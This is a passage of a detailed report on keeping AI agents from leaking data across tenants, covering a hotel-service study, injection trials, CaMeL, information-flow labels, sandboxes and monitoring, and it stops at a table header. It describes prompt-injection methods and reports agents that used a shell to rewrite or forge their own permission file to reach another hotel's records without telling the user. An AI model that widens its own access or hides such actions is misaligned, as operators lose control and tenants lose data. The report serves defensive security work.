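A hotel agent that reads guests' notes and can look up several hotels' records fits that description. Its provider can train or instruct the model to ignore hostile notes. The provider can also build the service so that an agent that follows a hostile note still cannot reach another hotel's records. Baig and colleagues set out to do this with a structural control, a defence that makes an action impossible to request or carry out, whatever the model outputs.

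Others had already recommended parts of this approach. In the Black Hat talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) told developers to attach the user's permissions to the model's tool calls behind the scenes and keep the permission system out of the context window. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes agents that apply an isolation policy based on which tenant made the request. Baig and colleagues add a full design and test it.

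### How the design works

In the vulnerable version of the hotel service, the model passes the hotel as an argument when it requests reservations. Baig and colleagues removed that argument. The new tool accepts details such as a booking's status, a start date and the number of rows. A guest can still write a note asking for hotel 18, but the model can't pass that number to the tool as the choice of hotel.

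The server gets the list of hotels it may search from the user's credential. The identity system signs each token with a private key, and any change to the token makes the signature invalid. A proxy in front of the server deletes any identity details that the sender has added to the request. During development, the team found that its code for reading the token accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, and treated them as ordinary ones. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same hotel. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

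A layer below the tools then adds the hotel filter to every query. If each tool had to add the filter itself, a service with 40 tools and 30 tables would have up to 1,200 places where a programmer could forget it. A query without the filter returns extra rows and no error message, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

Filtering only the main table is not enough, because queries often join it to other tables, such as the shared guest registry. In the audit, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel to another at least once. The worst link crossed in about one row in six, but another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a programmer could not have guessed which links mattered. The design adds the hotel condition to every joined table and lists them all in the audit log. This should also stop the registry from carrying hostile text between hotels,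 though it may hide a returning guest's details from a hotel that needs them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar control, called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every link a search system follows from one item to the next.

Finally, every result passes through one function that masks telephone numbers and email addresses and shortens dates of birth to the year. It leaves names visible because reception staff need to know who is arriving. The team gave the function no off switch because they expected that someone would eventually leave it off.

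### Filtering in the database or in the application

The filter can run in the database or in one module of the application, and the choice matters most when some code bypasses the filter.

In the database version, the application's account can read only views, which are stored queries that already contain the hotel filter. The database rejects any query that the application's code sends directly to the underlying tables. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in equivalent called row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table so that each user's queries return only the rows the rule allows. The hotel service runs on MySQL, which lacks this feature, so the team built views.

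In the application version, every query must go through one module that always adds the filter and rejects queries written as plain text. A programmer who forgets the filter gets an error. But the module's database account can read every hotel's rows, and so can any code that uses the account but bypasses the module.

| | Filter in the database | Filter in one application module |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The query fails with an error |
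| Code goes around the filter | The database refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |
| Changes to the production database | A view for each table, helper functions and restricted accounts | None |
| Speed for users with many hotels | Falls gradually | Falls sharply between 10 and 15 hotels |

The real service uses the weaker version because changing its production database requires formal approval. Baig and colleagues tested the stronger version on a local copy with the same table structure, and the database refused direct requests.

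Even the stronger version has a gap on MySQL. The application sets a variable that determines which hotels are allowed, and its account can change that variable at any time. SQL Server can lock the equivalent setting until the connection closes. The service opens a new connection for each request because a reused one could give the next user access to the previous user's hotels.

### The 373 trials

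Baig and colleagues tested the effect of removing the argument in 373 trials on eight models. Each agent did a hotel task for a test user who had access to three hotels and was working in one. A trial counted as a leak if a tool returned any row from another hotel. The researchers checked this in the server's log and ignored what the agent said it had done. The agents could only read data.

The agents used three versions of the service. The first had a tool with a hotel argument, and the server correctly checked that the user was authorized for that hotel. The second had no hotel argument and read the hotel from a session file. The third had the argument and the check, plus a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's records and to ignore any written request for them.

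Apart from a few harmless controls, every trial used one of three methods to try to get the agent to read another hotel's records. In the "plausible pretext" trials, the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for another hotel. In the second kind of trial, the user's message contained a false system directive, and in the third, a guest's note contained the instruction. The table shows how often each method led to a leak when the tool had a hotel argument and the agent had no standing rule.

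| Model | Plausible pretext | False system directive | Hostile guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

When given the plausible pretext, agents tried to read another hotel's records in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned them all 26 times. Claude complied with every plausible request, though it resisted all of the hostile text. Several agents raised a concern about permission but supplied the data anyway. One pointed out that a successful tool call did not prove the user had clearance and asked the user to confirm it, but included the figures in the same answer.

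These 26 leaks show that a correct entitlement check does not keep an agent to the hotel its user is working in. They do not show an outsider manipulating the agent, because the user made the request and was entitled to all three hotels. A real portfolio manager might need that comparison. The false directives also came in the user's own message. Cross-tenant manipulation requires text written by someone other than the user. Only the guest notes met that condition, and only Gemini obeyed them.

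When the tools had no hotel argument, every call that named another hotel failed. In 24 of the 56 plausible-pretext trials, agents visibly tried to reach another hotel. The true number may be higher, because agents connected through MCP could not make such a request, so they left no failed attempts in the log.

Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that combined hostile text with one of the two protected versions. That result adds little, because they ran those trials only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted the same text without any protection.

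### Agents that widened their own access

Leaks still occurred in 12 of the 56 trials without a hotel argument. The researchers had stored the permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and many of the agents had a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Eleven of 13 Gemini agents and one of 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents used the shell to change the permitted hotel to the other one, then ran the tool again. Nobody had told them to do this, and none of them mentioned it to the user.

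Seven of these agents edited the file they had been given, and five wrote a new one elsewhere. The researchers' first detector checked only whether the file's location had changed, so it missed the seven that edited the original file. The researchers found those by checking which hotel was in force at each call.

Some agents used a file from another trial, which gave them access to that trial's version of the tool. The server's log attributed their calls to the trial that owned the file. At first, this made it look as if a Claude agent had obeyed an injection when another agent had caused the leak. The researchers used the times of the calls to exclude such cases. Many real logs identify callers by their credentials, so they could misattribute calls in the same way after credentials are stolen.

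The deployed service keeps the list of permitted hotels in a signed token, so an agent cannot add one by editing the text. Baig and colleagues sent the live server seven requests with missing, altered or forged credentials, and it rejected all of them, which is good evidence that it resists forgery. But an agent that finds someone else's genuine token could still use it, as the agents that borrowed files might have done, so the provider also has to keep tokens where agents cannot reach them.

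Shell access alone does not explain the forgeries. In a controlled comparison, Claude caused no leaks in 15 trials with a shell or in 15 without one. An agent needs some way to change the file, but whether it does so depends on the model. A provider can control an agent's access more reliably than what the agent does with it, so Baig and colleagues recommend limiting access.

### Would a rule in the prompt do as well?

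The agents leaked in none of the 33 plausible-pretext trials with the standing instruction, compared with 12 of 56 without the hotel argument. But the two groups of trials used different sets of models. The researchers tried the instruction only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which did not leak without the hotel argument either. They did not test it on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that forged their access.

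The GPT-5.6 models had also refused the plausible request without the rule, so their 15 trials are weak evidence of its effect. The rule is a single sentence and easy to add, but it had a large effect on Claude. The same kind of request caused a leak in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of 18 with it.

Baig and colleagues reply that the rule's clean record in 33 trials shows how models behaved and is not a guarantee. The true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%. The rule could also fail if someone deleted it, a user offered a more persuasive reason, or the provider changed models. A change of model can matter a lot, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the false directive in all 18 trials and its GPT-5.6 models obeyed it in none of 15. If the tool has no hotel argument, no prompt can make the agent supply one.

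The distinction is sound, but the guarantee covers only the tool. The system can still leak through the token, the filter, the joins or anything else the agent can reach. A weakness in the test system's file storage was enough to cause a leak even though the tool had no tenant argument. The structural design has the advantage that engineers can find and close such gaps one by one, which they cannot do with a model's possible responses. A provider could use both the rule, to discourage improper requests, and the design, to limit the damage from any that occur.

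### One hotel or the whole entitlement?

The experiment tested a stricter boundary than the design guarantees. In the trials without a hotel argument, the session file named the single hotel the user was working in. The formal design allows the tool to return rows from every hotel in the user's token, but this would have counted as a leak in the experiment.

To get the stricter result in practice, a provider would have to put the current hotel in the signed credential. Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that lists the user's hotels and accepts a choice, which the server then checks. But if the model makes that choice, a guest's note can influence it again, and the same risk exists wherever a model can widen its own access.

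### What the filter costs

Databases use indexes, sorted lists that let them find one hotel's rows without reading the whole table. This works well when the query compares the hotel column directly with a value. Here the session has a list of permitted hotels, and the obvious ways to check membership in that list apply a function to the column, so the database has to go through the entire index.

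In a test with three hotels, one such query took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it so that the database first turned the list into a small temporary table and then looked up each hotel. The new query returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster. The improvement depends on an index on the hotel column, which about a fifth of the tables open to the tools lacked.

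The application module cannot use the rewritten query, because the rewrite has to sit inside a view. Its queries had a different problem:

| Hotels in the entitlement | Application module | Database views |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
| 10 | 1.07 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
| 15 | 10.0 seconds | Not measured |
| 20 | 10.1 seconds | 1.55 seconds |

The database's query planner, which chooses how to run each query, stopped using the hotel index once a query covered somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels. It switched to an index on deleted records, and the queries became about nine times slower. The slowdown affects portfolio operators, who also have the most records to lose if someone manipulates their agent. Baig and colleagues think an index combining the hotel and deletion columns would fix this, but they could not test it because they had a read-only copy of the database.

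Opening a new connection for every request added another 638 milliseconds. The team had called this delay negligible but withdrew the claim after measuring the delay. It would probably be shorter elsewhere, because the test connection ran through a private network link.

The filter can also make answers wrong. In one heavily used table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. This protects privacy, but an agent that adds up the visible rows could give a manager a total that is far too low.

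#### One company's system

Three of the four authors are affiliated with the company that runs the service. They had unusual access to a working system and reported several results that reflect badly on it, but outsiders cannot check much of this. The company withholds the size of its database, and other researchers have to ask for the data and code. The team tested the deployed filter with one real user's entitlement, querying every table open to the tools, and found no rows from outside that entitlement. It did not compare the design with a rival one or measure how long a user waits for a complete answer.

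The timings depend on this company's tables and may not apply to another service. The point about the missing argument should apply more widely because it follows from how tool calls work. The warning about writable files should too, because it depends on what the agent can reach rather than on the hotel database.

### Access checks on document search

Agents also search document collections, where a tenant's data can appear without anyone naming that tenant. Arceo and Narsing tested four ways of running such a search. They varied whether the customer's software (the client) or the provider's server ran the agent's sequence of model and tool calls, and whether the search checked permissions.

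The study used 300 documents created for three departments of an imaginary company. Each arrangement was tested with 300 ordinary requests for another department's documents and 90 that used prompt injection. The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of test requests for another tenant's data that return at least some of it. The tenants in these tests were departments of one organisation, and a successful attacker could read documents.

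| Who runs the agent's steps | Permission check | Leakage rate, ordinary requests | Leakage rate, prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80% |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, nearly every request succeeded, because the search returned whichever documents matched best. The prompt injections needed no special power over the model, and the check stopped them by keeping the documents out of the model's context window.

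The two arrangements with permission checks have the same leakage rate, but running the agent's steps on the server can give better protection. When the client runs the agent, the client chooses which search to call, so an attacker who alters it could call an unchecked search and the leakage rate would return to 100%. Running the steps on the server removes that choice, as long as the server does not leave an unchecked search open to customers.

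The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Moving the agent's steps to the server added about three seconds to each answer, and the server handled about half as many requests per second under heavy load. Arceo and Narsing consider running those steps on the client reasonable when all the tenants trust one another.

#### Filtering before or after the search

A service can also check permissions too late. As with shared memories, a search that picks the best matches from everyone's documents and then removes the forbidden ones may return few results. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this method, the search leaked nothing. It found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100, but only 10% in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000, so the agent would have had very little to work with. A tenant could in principle make this worse by adding many documents on another tenant's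 subject, which would disrupt the victim's agent without reading any of the victim's documents. Databases that apply the tenant filter during the search avoid the problem.

Late checks may also expose data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites one in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter exposed none, so the figure probably depends on whether a study counts everything the search fetches or only what gets past the filter. In another study in the survey, row-level security reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

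All such filters need correct labels. Liu and colleagues removed the owner labels from 12.5% of documents in their test and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The model then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Refusing access to unlabelled documents would prevent this, but rows would then go missing, as they did in the hotel service.

Questions about company databases can be harder to check than document searches, because one question may cover both permitted and forbidden data. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking which person or business the question concerns, which area of data it needs and which fields the answer may show. Software outside the model should make these checks before the query runs. If a manager asked for hotel 17's bookings and its staff's salaries, the service could then provide the bookings and withhold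 the salaries.

Arceo and Narsing used invented data and tested their own system, as most researchers in this field do. Liu and colleagues had some concern about whether the evaluation was independent in 109 of the 118 studies, and 92% of the studies reported that their defence worked. The zeros in these tests are believable where a simple rule explains them, but they do not show how often real companies configure the rule correctly.

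#### Would separate systems avoid the problem?

A provider could give each tenant its own model and database, so that keeping their data apart doesn't depend on a shared search. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three simulated departments. None of their prompts obtained another department's data. But two of 35 attempts to guess database credentials or exploit leaked ones succeeded, and two of 20 log entries exposed data through a logging system the departments shared. These attacks read data across boundaries within one organisation. The tests were small, and their results partly reflect how the researchers set up the passwords and logs, so the rates mean little. They illustrate that tenants with separate models can still share other systems.

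### What a permitted user can still infer

A database that returns only permitted rows may still reveal information about the others. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied databases that sometimes search everyone's rows and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. In PostgreSQL, the response takes slightly longer if the search matched hidden rows. In a simulated hospital group, a user with access to one clinic's patients could reconstruct complete records from other clinics by running many increasingly narrow queries. The attacker read data reserved for other users of the same organisation's database, and did not manipulate an agent.

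This attack works only if the model has considerable freedom to write queries. An attacker can do much less with a hotel tool that accepts only a status, a date and a number of rows than with one that lets the model write its own database queries. So a provider that relies on row-level security still has a reason to limit what its agents' tools accept.

Espiritu and Cash closed the timing leak in their test by building indexes that begin with the clinic and rewriting the access rule so that the database could use them. The database then searched only the user's own clinic, and the attacker's guesses were no better than chance. Neither change was enough alone. Baig and colleagues want a similar index, beginning with the hotel, to make their queries faster, and this kind of change could improve privacy too. The approach does not work for every access rule, particularly one that needs complicated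 checks on each row.

### Misuse and poisoned data inside one tenant

An agent confined to one hotel can still misuse its access there, for example by following instructions in a hostile note to cancel bookings. The hotel design checks a user's role before running a sensitive tool, but the roles do not distinguish between individual rows or columns. Its audit log records which tables a query used but not which filter applied, so investigators cannot tell from the log whether a query was for the right hotel or the wrong one when the user is entitled to access both.

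The structural controls also let poisoned data through when it belongs to the right tenant. A guest's note is part of the hotel's records, so the filter correctly delivers it to that hotel's agent. The filter checks who owns the note but cannot detect whether its contents are true or contain an instruction.

Providers can try to detect poisoned documents, but the evidence is discouraging. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted to a detector made it miss up to about 96% of malicious documents. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), which tested attacks on large document indexes, found that defences either discarded many harmless documents or still let a considerable share of attacks succeed. Taking the choice of tenant away from the agent could stop a rival hotel that books a room to leave a hostile note from reaching other hotels' records, but the rival could still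 mislead the agent at the hotel where it booked.

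## What else can contain a manipulated agent, and who has to act?

Preventing an agent from choosing its cloud provider does not stop hostile text from making it misuse its access at its current provider, so providers and customers need other defences. Some act on text before the agent reads it, some between reading and acting, and some where data leaves the system. Restricting the agent's credentials and the machine it runs on also limits the damage.

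### Filters and trained resistance

A filter scans incoming text for hostile instructions, and training can teach a model to ignore them. Both can help with any content channel, from booking notes to web pages, and neither requires changes to the agent's tools. They work best against attackers who reuse an old attack unchanged.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, two of which mainly target users who try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. The new tests used adaptive attackers, which try some wording, see how close it came to working, and revise it. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones succeeded 96% of the time.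 Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

The attackers in the research had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score. An outsider would rarely have that much information. But on a shared platform, an attacker may be able to rent the same agent as the victim and test notes on their own records until one works. The provider could look for accounts that do this, since it can see the failed attempts.

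Newer models resist manipulation better, but not yet well enough to make other defenses unnecessary. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models against teams of 16 AI agents that worked together on each attack, sharing notes and a total of up to 320 attempts. The agents tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, for example to record someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each target resisted the strongest attacker, a team running Gemini 4 Argon.

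| Target model | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Against weaker attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 96% of attacks within 150 attempts, so a model's resistance may weaken as attackers get better models. The unwanted tool calls were harmless, and a model might have refused dangerous ones, so the figures do not measure rates of theft. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model and did not test any Claude or GPT models.

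*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections mostly collected from real websites. Replayed unchanged, these worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, they worked on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Making an agent change something was harder than making it give a false answer, with success rates of 8% and 41% respectively against Sonnet 5.

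The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that was best at detection in this study, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the job wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the page format. If an agent read a million pages a day and 100 of them were hostile, even a 1.35% rate would produce about 13,500 false alarms a day.

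Running the filter as a separate step can still be worthwhile. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had labelled the text as an attack when asked only to classify it.

An agent's setting also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Customers therefore cannot assume that a vendor's best published figure applies to their own agents.

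### Keeping the ticket away from the planner

Some systems are designed so that the model reading hostile text cannot choose the agent's actions, even if it obeys the text. The best known is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes CaMeL as having a planning model, a quarantined model without tools, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan.

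Suppose an administrator asks an agent to summarize support ticket 812 for the engineer on duty. The customer who wrote the ticket has hidden an instruction in it to include the text of ticket 700, which belongs to someone else, in the summary.

1. The planning model reads the administrator's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that opens ticket 812, summarises it and sends the summary to the engineer.
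2. The interpreter opens the ticket, stores the text and labels it with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and writes the summary. If it obeys the hidden instruction, it can only write a bad summary, because it has no tools.
4. The interpreter checks the summary's label against a policy on who may receive such text, and then sends it.

Ticket 812 cannot add a step that opens ticket 700, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened ticket 812. The design is a structural control, so cleverer wording does not help the attacker add a step.

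The attacker can still mislead the engineer with a false summary. They may also influence any choice the program leaves open. For example, if the program alerts one team when the quarantined model rates a ticket urgent and another when it does not, the customer can affect which team gets the alert. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels do not secure every plan if they track data but not such choices. In the example above, the team's name would carry a trusted label even though the customer's text had selected it. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to label these choices as well.

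#### When one agent instructs another

The protection can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database remained in the summary, which the coordinator put into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

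The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate fields, and the receiving planner cannot read the data field. Across five models, each tested with 949 attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the test gives little evidence of how the undefended models would handle a determined attacker.

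CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to its steps before seeing any data. If a ticket refers to another ticket, for example, a CaMeL agent can read the second one only if its plan already allowed for that.

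### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more flexible because the model can decide what to do as it goes along, while software outside it labels everything it reads and checks those labels before each tool call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the text came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When an agent combines several sources, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result.

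In the ticket example, suppose customer A wrote ticket 812, customer B wrote ticket 700, and support staff can read both. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction and opens ticket 700, the people who may see its output are

{A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}

where ∩ means "those on both lists". Copying the text into ticket 812 would show it to customer A, who is not on the resulting list, so the software blocks the call. A summary for the engineer can still go through, because the engineer is on the staff. The lists could name tenants instead of people, which would prevent an agent working for two hotels from sending one hotel's records to the other.

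Confidentiality labels do not stop the agent from damaging a record that it is allowed to change. To prevent that, the operator can set a tool to refuse calls once the agent has read untrusted text. This is safe but restrictive, because a support agent could not update any records after reading its first ticket. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that one untrusted item normally marks the rest of the run as untrusted. Microsoft's software can keep such text away from the main model and have a quarantined model process it, which requires a second model call.

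Microsoft added this system, called FIDES, to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper behind FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility" on a standard benchmark. GitHub's MCP server can supply labels if a customer turns them on, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for some tools. Developers can try the method now, but it is not yet a normal part of the products most companies buy.

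Two current defaults would leave gaps. FIDES treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, although a malicious colleague or someone using a hijacked employee account could have written it. An attack between users of one organisation, like the ServiceNow ticket test, could then pass the integrity check, though the confidentiality check might still stop the data from leaving.

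### Limits on each agent and each call

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote a guide for companies that already run agents. They advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. Help Net Security summarises the guide in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Meta's similar "Rule of Two" allows an agent only two of three such abilities unless a person supervises it, and treats changing records and communicating with outsiders as one ability.

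The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce needed an agent that could read a stranger's web form, access customer records and contact an outside address. If the company had removed any one of these abilities, the records could not have leaked that way, though the form might still have led the agent to mislead an employee.

A manager can apply the rule without studying the model, but many useful agents break it. A hotel agent that answers guests' emails has to read them, look up the guests' bookings and reply. The hotel could split the job, with one agent turning each email into a few fixed fields, such as the arrival time, and another using only those fields. The split would not help if the agents could pass free text to each other or recruit one another, as agents did in the ServiceNow test.

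Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default-deny checks on tool calls the most important pattern for agent security. A policy engine, a program separate from the model, blocks each call unless a rule allows it. This works even if the model has already followed hostile instructions. Unlike a list of permitted tools, the rules can also depend on the values in a call. In an example from Microsoft, the rule for a chat tool looks up the channel's members. If some of them could not read the original data and the agent has read untrusted text, a person must approve the message before it is sent.

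Someone has to write these rules. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to provide an output description, a labelling function and a policy for each tool, so a server with 40 tools could need up to 120 of these items, although built-in policies can save some of the work. The rules also have to be strict enough to stop an attack without blocking legitimate work. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents a Microsoft toolkit that enforces policies on agents' actions at runtime, but a company still has to decide what its policies should be.

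Checking each call separately would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the attack combined two steps that were each permitted. The policy engine needs a record of what the agent has read, which information-flow labels provide.

### Credentials for one task and one organisation

A credential that covers one task and expires soon after limits what a manipulated agent or a thief can do with it. A token that works for one hotel for 15 minutes gives anyone who copies it at most 15 minutes of access to that hotel. In the Drift theft, by contrast, the attacker used stolen tokens for at least ten days. But a short lifetime helps little if the attacker can also steal whatever the system uses to issue new tokens. It also doesn't stop an agent from obeying a hostile note while its token is still valid.

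Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that an agent never retrieve a record its user could not open in the normal application. Like on-behalf-of tokens, this rule offers little protection when the user is an administrator or runs 40 hotels, unless the provider also limits the credential to the task.

Agents also access credentials that nobody meant them to use. In a small test by Goel, an agent running GPT-5.1 accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs of one scenario. An operator can prevent this by removing secrets that the task does not need, whichever model the agent uses.

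A service also has to check which organisation a caller belongs to. In the first Azure SRE Agent flaw, the service confirmed that a stranger's token was genuine but not that it came from the organisation that owned the agent. The missing check compares two identifiers and takes almost no compute. Checking is harder when outsiders legitimately need to connect, such as a contractor who manages several companies' systems. The owner then needs to approve each outside organisation by name and review the list when contracts end.

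These checks reflect zero trust, an approach that NIST, the US standards agency, describes in formal guidance. Under zero trust, a service verifies identity and permission for each request and does not trust callers just because they are on an internal network. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent passes every such check.

### Separate sandboxes

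In the Rogue Agent test, code that took over one agent changed system files that other agents used. Running each agent in its own sandbox prevents this. If each session has its own sandbox, deleting it when the conversation ends also removes anything an attacker left in its files.

The main drawbacks of giving each session its own sandbox are memory use and start-up time. If a service has 500 conversations open at once and each sandbox takes 512 MiB, the sandboxes need 250 GiB in total, including those waiting for a user to type. A provider could keep one sandbox per tenant for low-risk work and create one per session for agents that run code or read text from strangers.

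A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Check Point's attack on ChatGPT and the theft of credentials from Vertex AI both used internal services outside the sandbox. Goel describes a similar problem with agents that start automated jobs for testing and releasing software. The agent may be in a tight sandbox while the job it starts has production passwords and permission to deploy code. The provider therefore also has to restrict the services and jobs that an agent can reach from inside the sandbox.

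### Watching what an agent does

Attestation traditionally means proving that a machine is running the software it should. Li and colleagues apply the idea to agents' behaviour in AEGIS, a system for research clusters where many users share computers and storage. In their scenarios, an attacker plants text in a shared folder or a compromised tool, and another user's agent reads it and sends out research data. The attacker thus steers the agent and reads data across a boundary between users or projects.

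Before a job starts, AEGIS creates a signed profile of what the agent may do, including which files, tools and network addresses it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on each computer records the agent's requests to the operating system and reports them to a central verifier every second. If the agent breaks its profile, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its file access, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also checks whether one agent writes a file that another reads soon after, since two hijacked agents could smuggle data that way.

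AEGIS detected all four of the researchers' attacks in each of three trials, typically after half a second. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. Monitoring slowed programs that only opened or read files by 24% to 28%, but in a simulation of 500 agents doing mixed work the overhead was about 4%. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, though with so few actions the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

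AEGIS responds only after the agent has broken a rule. The test attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but at one gigabit per second an attacker could send about 62 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS also cannot detect misuse that the profile allows. If the agent may read a dataset and send 10 megabytes a day to its model provider, an attacker could leak a little of the data each day without exceeding the limit. Li and colleagues say people should review the profiles in high-security settings, particularly since a language model can write them.

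AEGIS depends on the cluster's operator controlling the job scheduler and the monitored machines, so a tenant could not install it on a cloud provider's servers. The provider could build something similar, but AEGIS has so far run only as a research prototype, and its larger tests were simulations.

### Rules on where data can go

Approving a domain such as github.com allows traffic to every account on it, so an outgoing filter needs to check who owns the destination, and sometimes who can read it. The table compares three kinds of rule for an agent that has read a company's private code.

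| Destination | Rule by domain | Rule by account | Rule by who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's private repository | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An attacker's repository on the same site | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A public comment on the company's own project | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A rule based on the account can only be enforced where the account is visible. The destination service can enforce it, as Johann Rehberger suggested for Claude. A company can also send its agents' traffic through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that decrypts each request and checks the account or repository. The proxy could also swap any access token the agent supplies for the company's own. That would have made the testers' token useless in the Mandiant test, but the proxy would still have needed to check the repository, because the testers could have given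 the company's account access to it.

These rules take more work to maintain than a list of domains, because each service identifies accounts in its own way. The proxy also handles passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. A rule based on who can open each destination needs an up-to-date list of those people, and the list may change after the data arrives.

No exit rule can close every route, because an agent has to communicate with its model. Li and colleagues note that this connection is encrypted, permitted and busy enough to hide stolen data. Locking the connection to a set account stops an attacker from substituting their own, and limiting its volume can reduce how much data leaves unnoticed. Exit rules also don't prevent damage inside the system, such as a cancelled booking.

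### Human approval and logs

Asking a person to approve an action can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed. But if an agent makes 2,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours. Microsoft warns that constant requests make people less vigilant. It suggests asking for approval only when it matters, such as when an action would show information to someone who couldn't already see it, and telling the reviewer where the untrusted text came from. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is. The approval must also come from someone other than the attacker, since in BodySnatcher the attacker was able to give it.

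Logs help people find and repair damage but do not prevent it. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. It also recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running during that month. Automatic limits can suspend an agent in the meantime if it makes far more calls than expected. Complete logs contain whatever secrets the agent saw, so they need the same separation between tenants as the original data.

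### Who can fix what

| Task | What the provider can do | What the customer can do |
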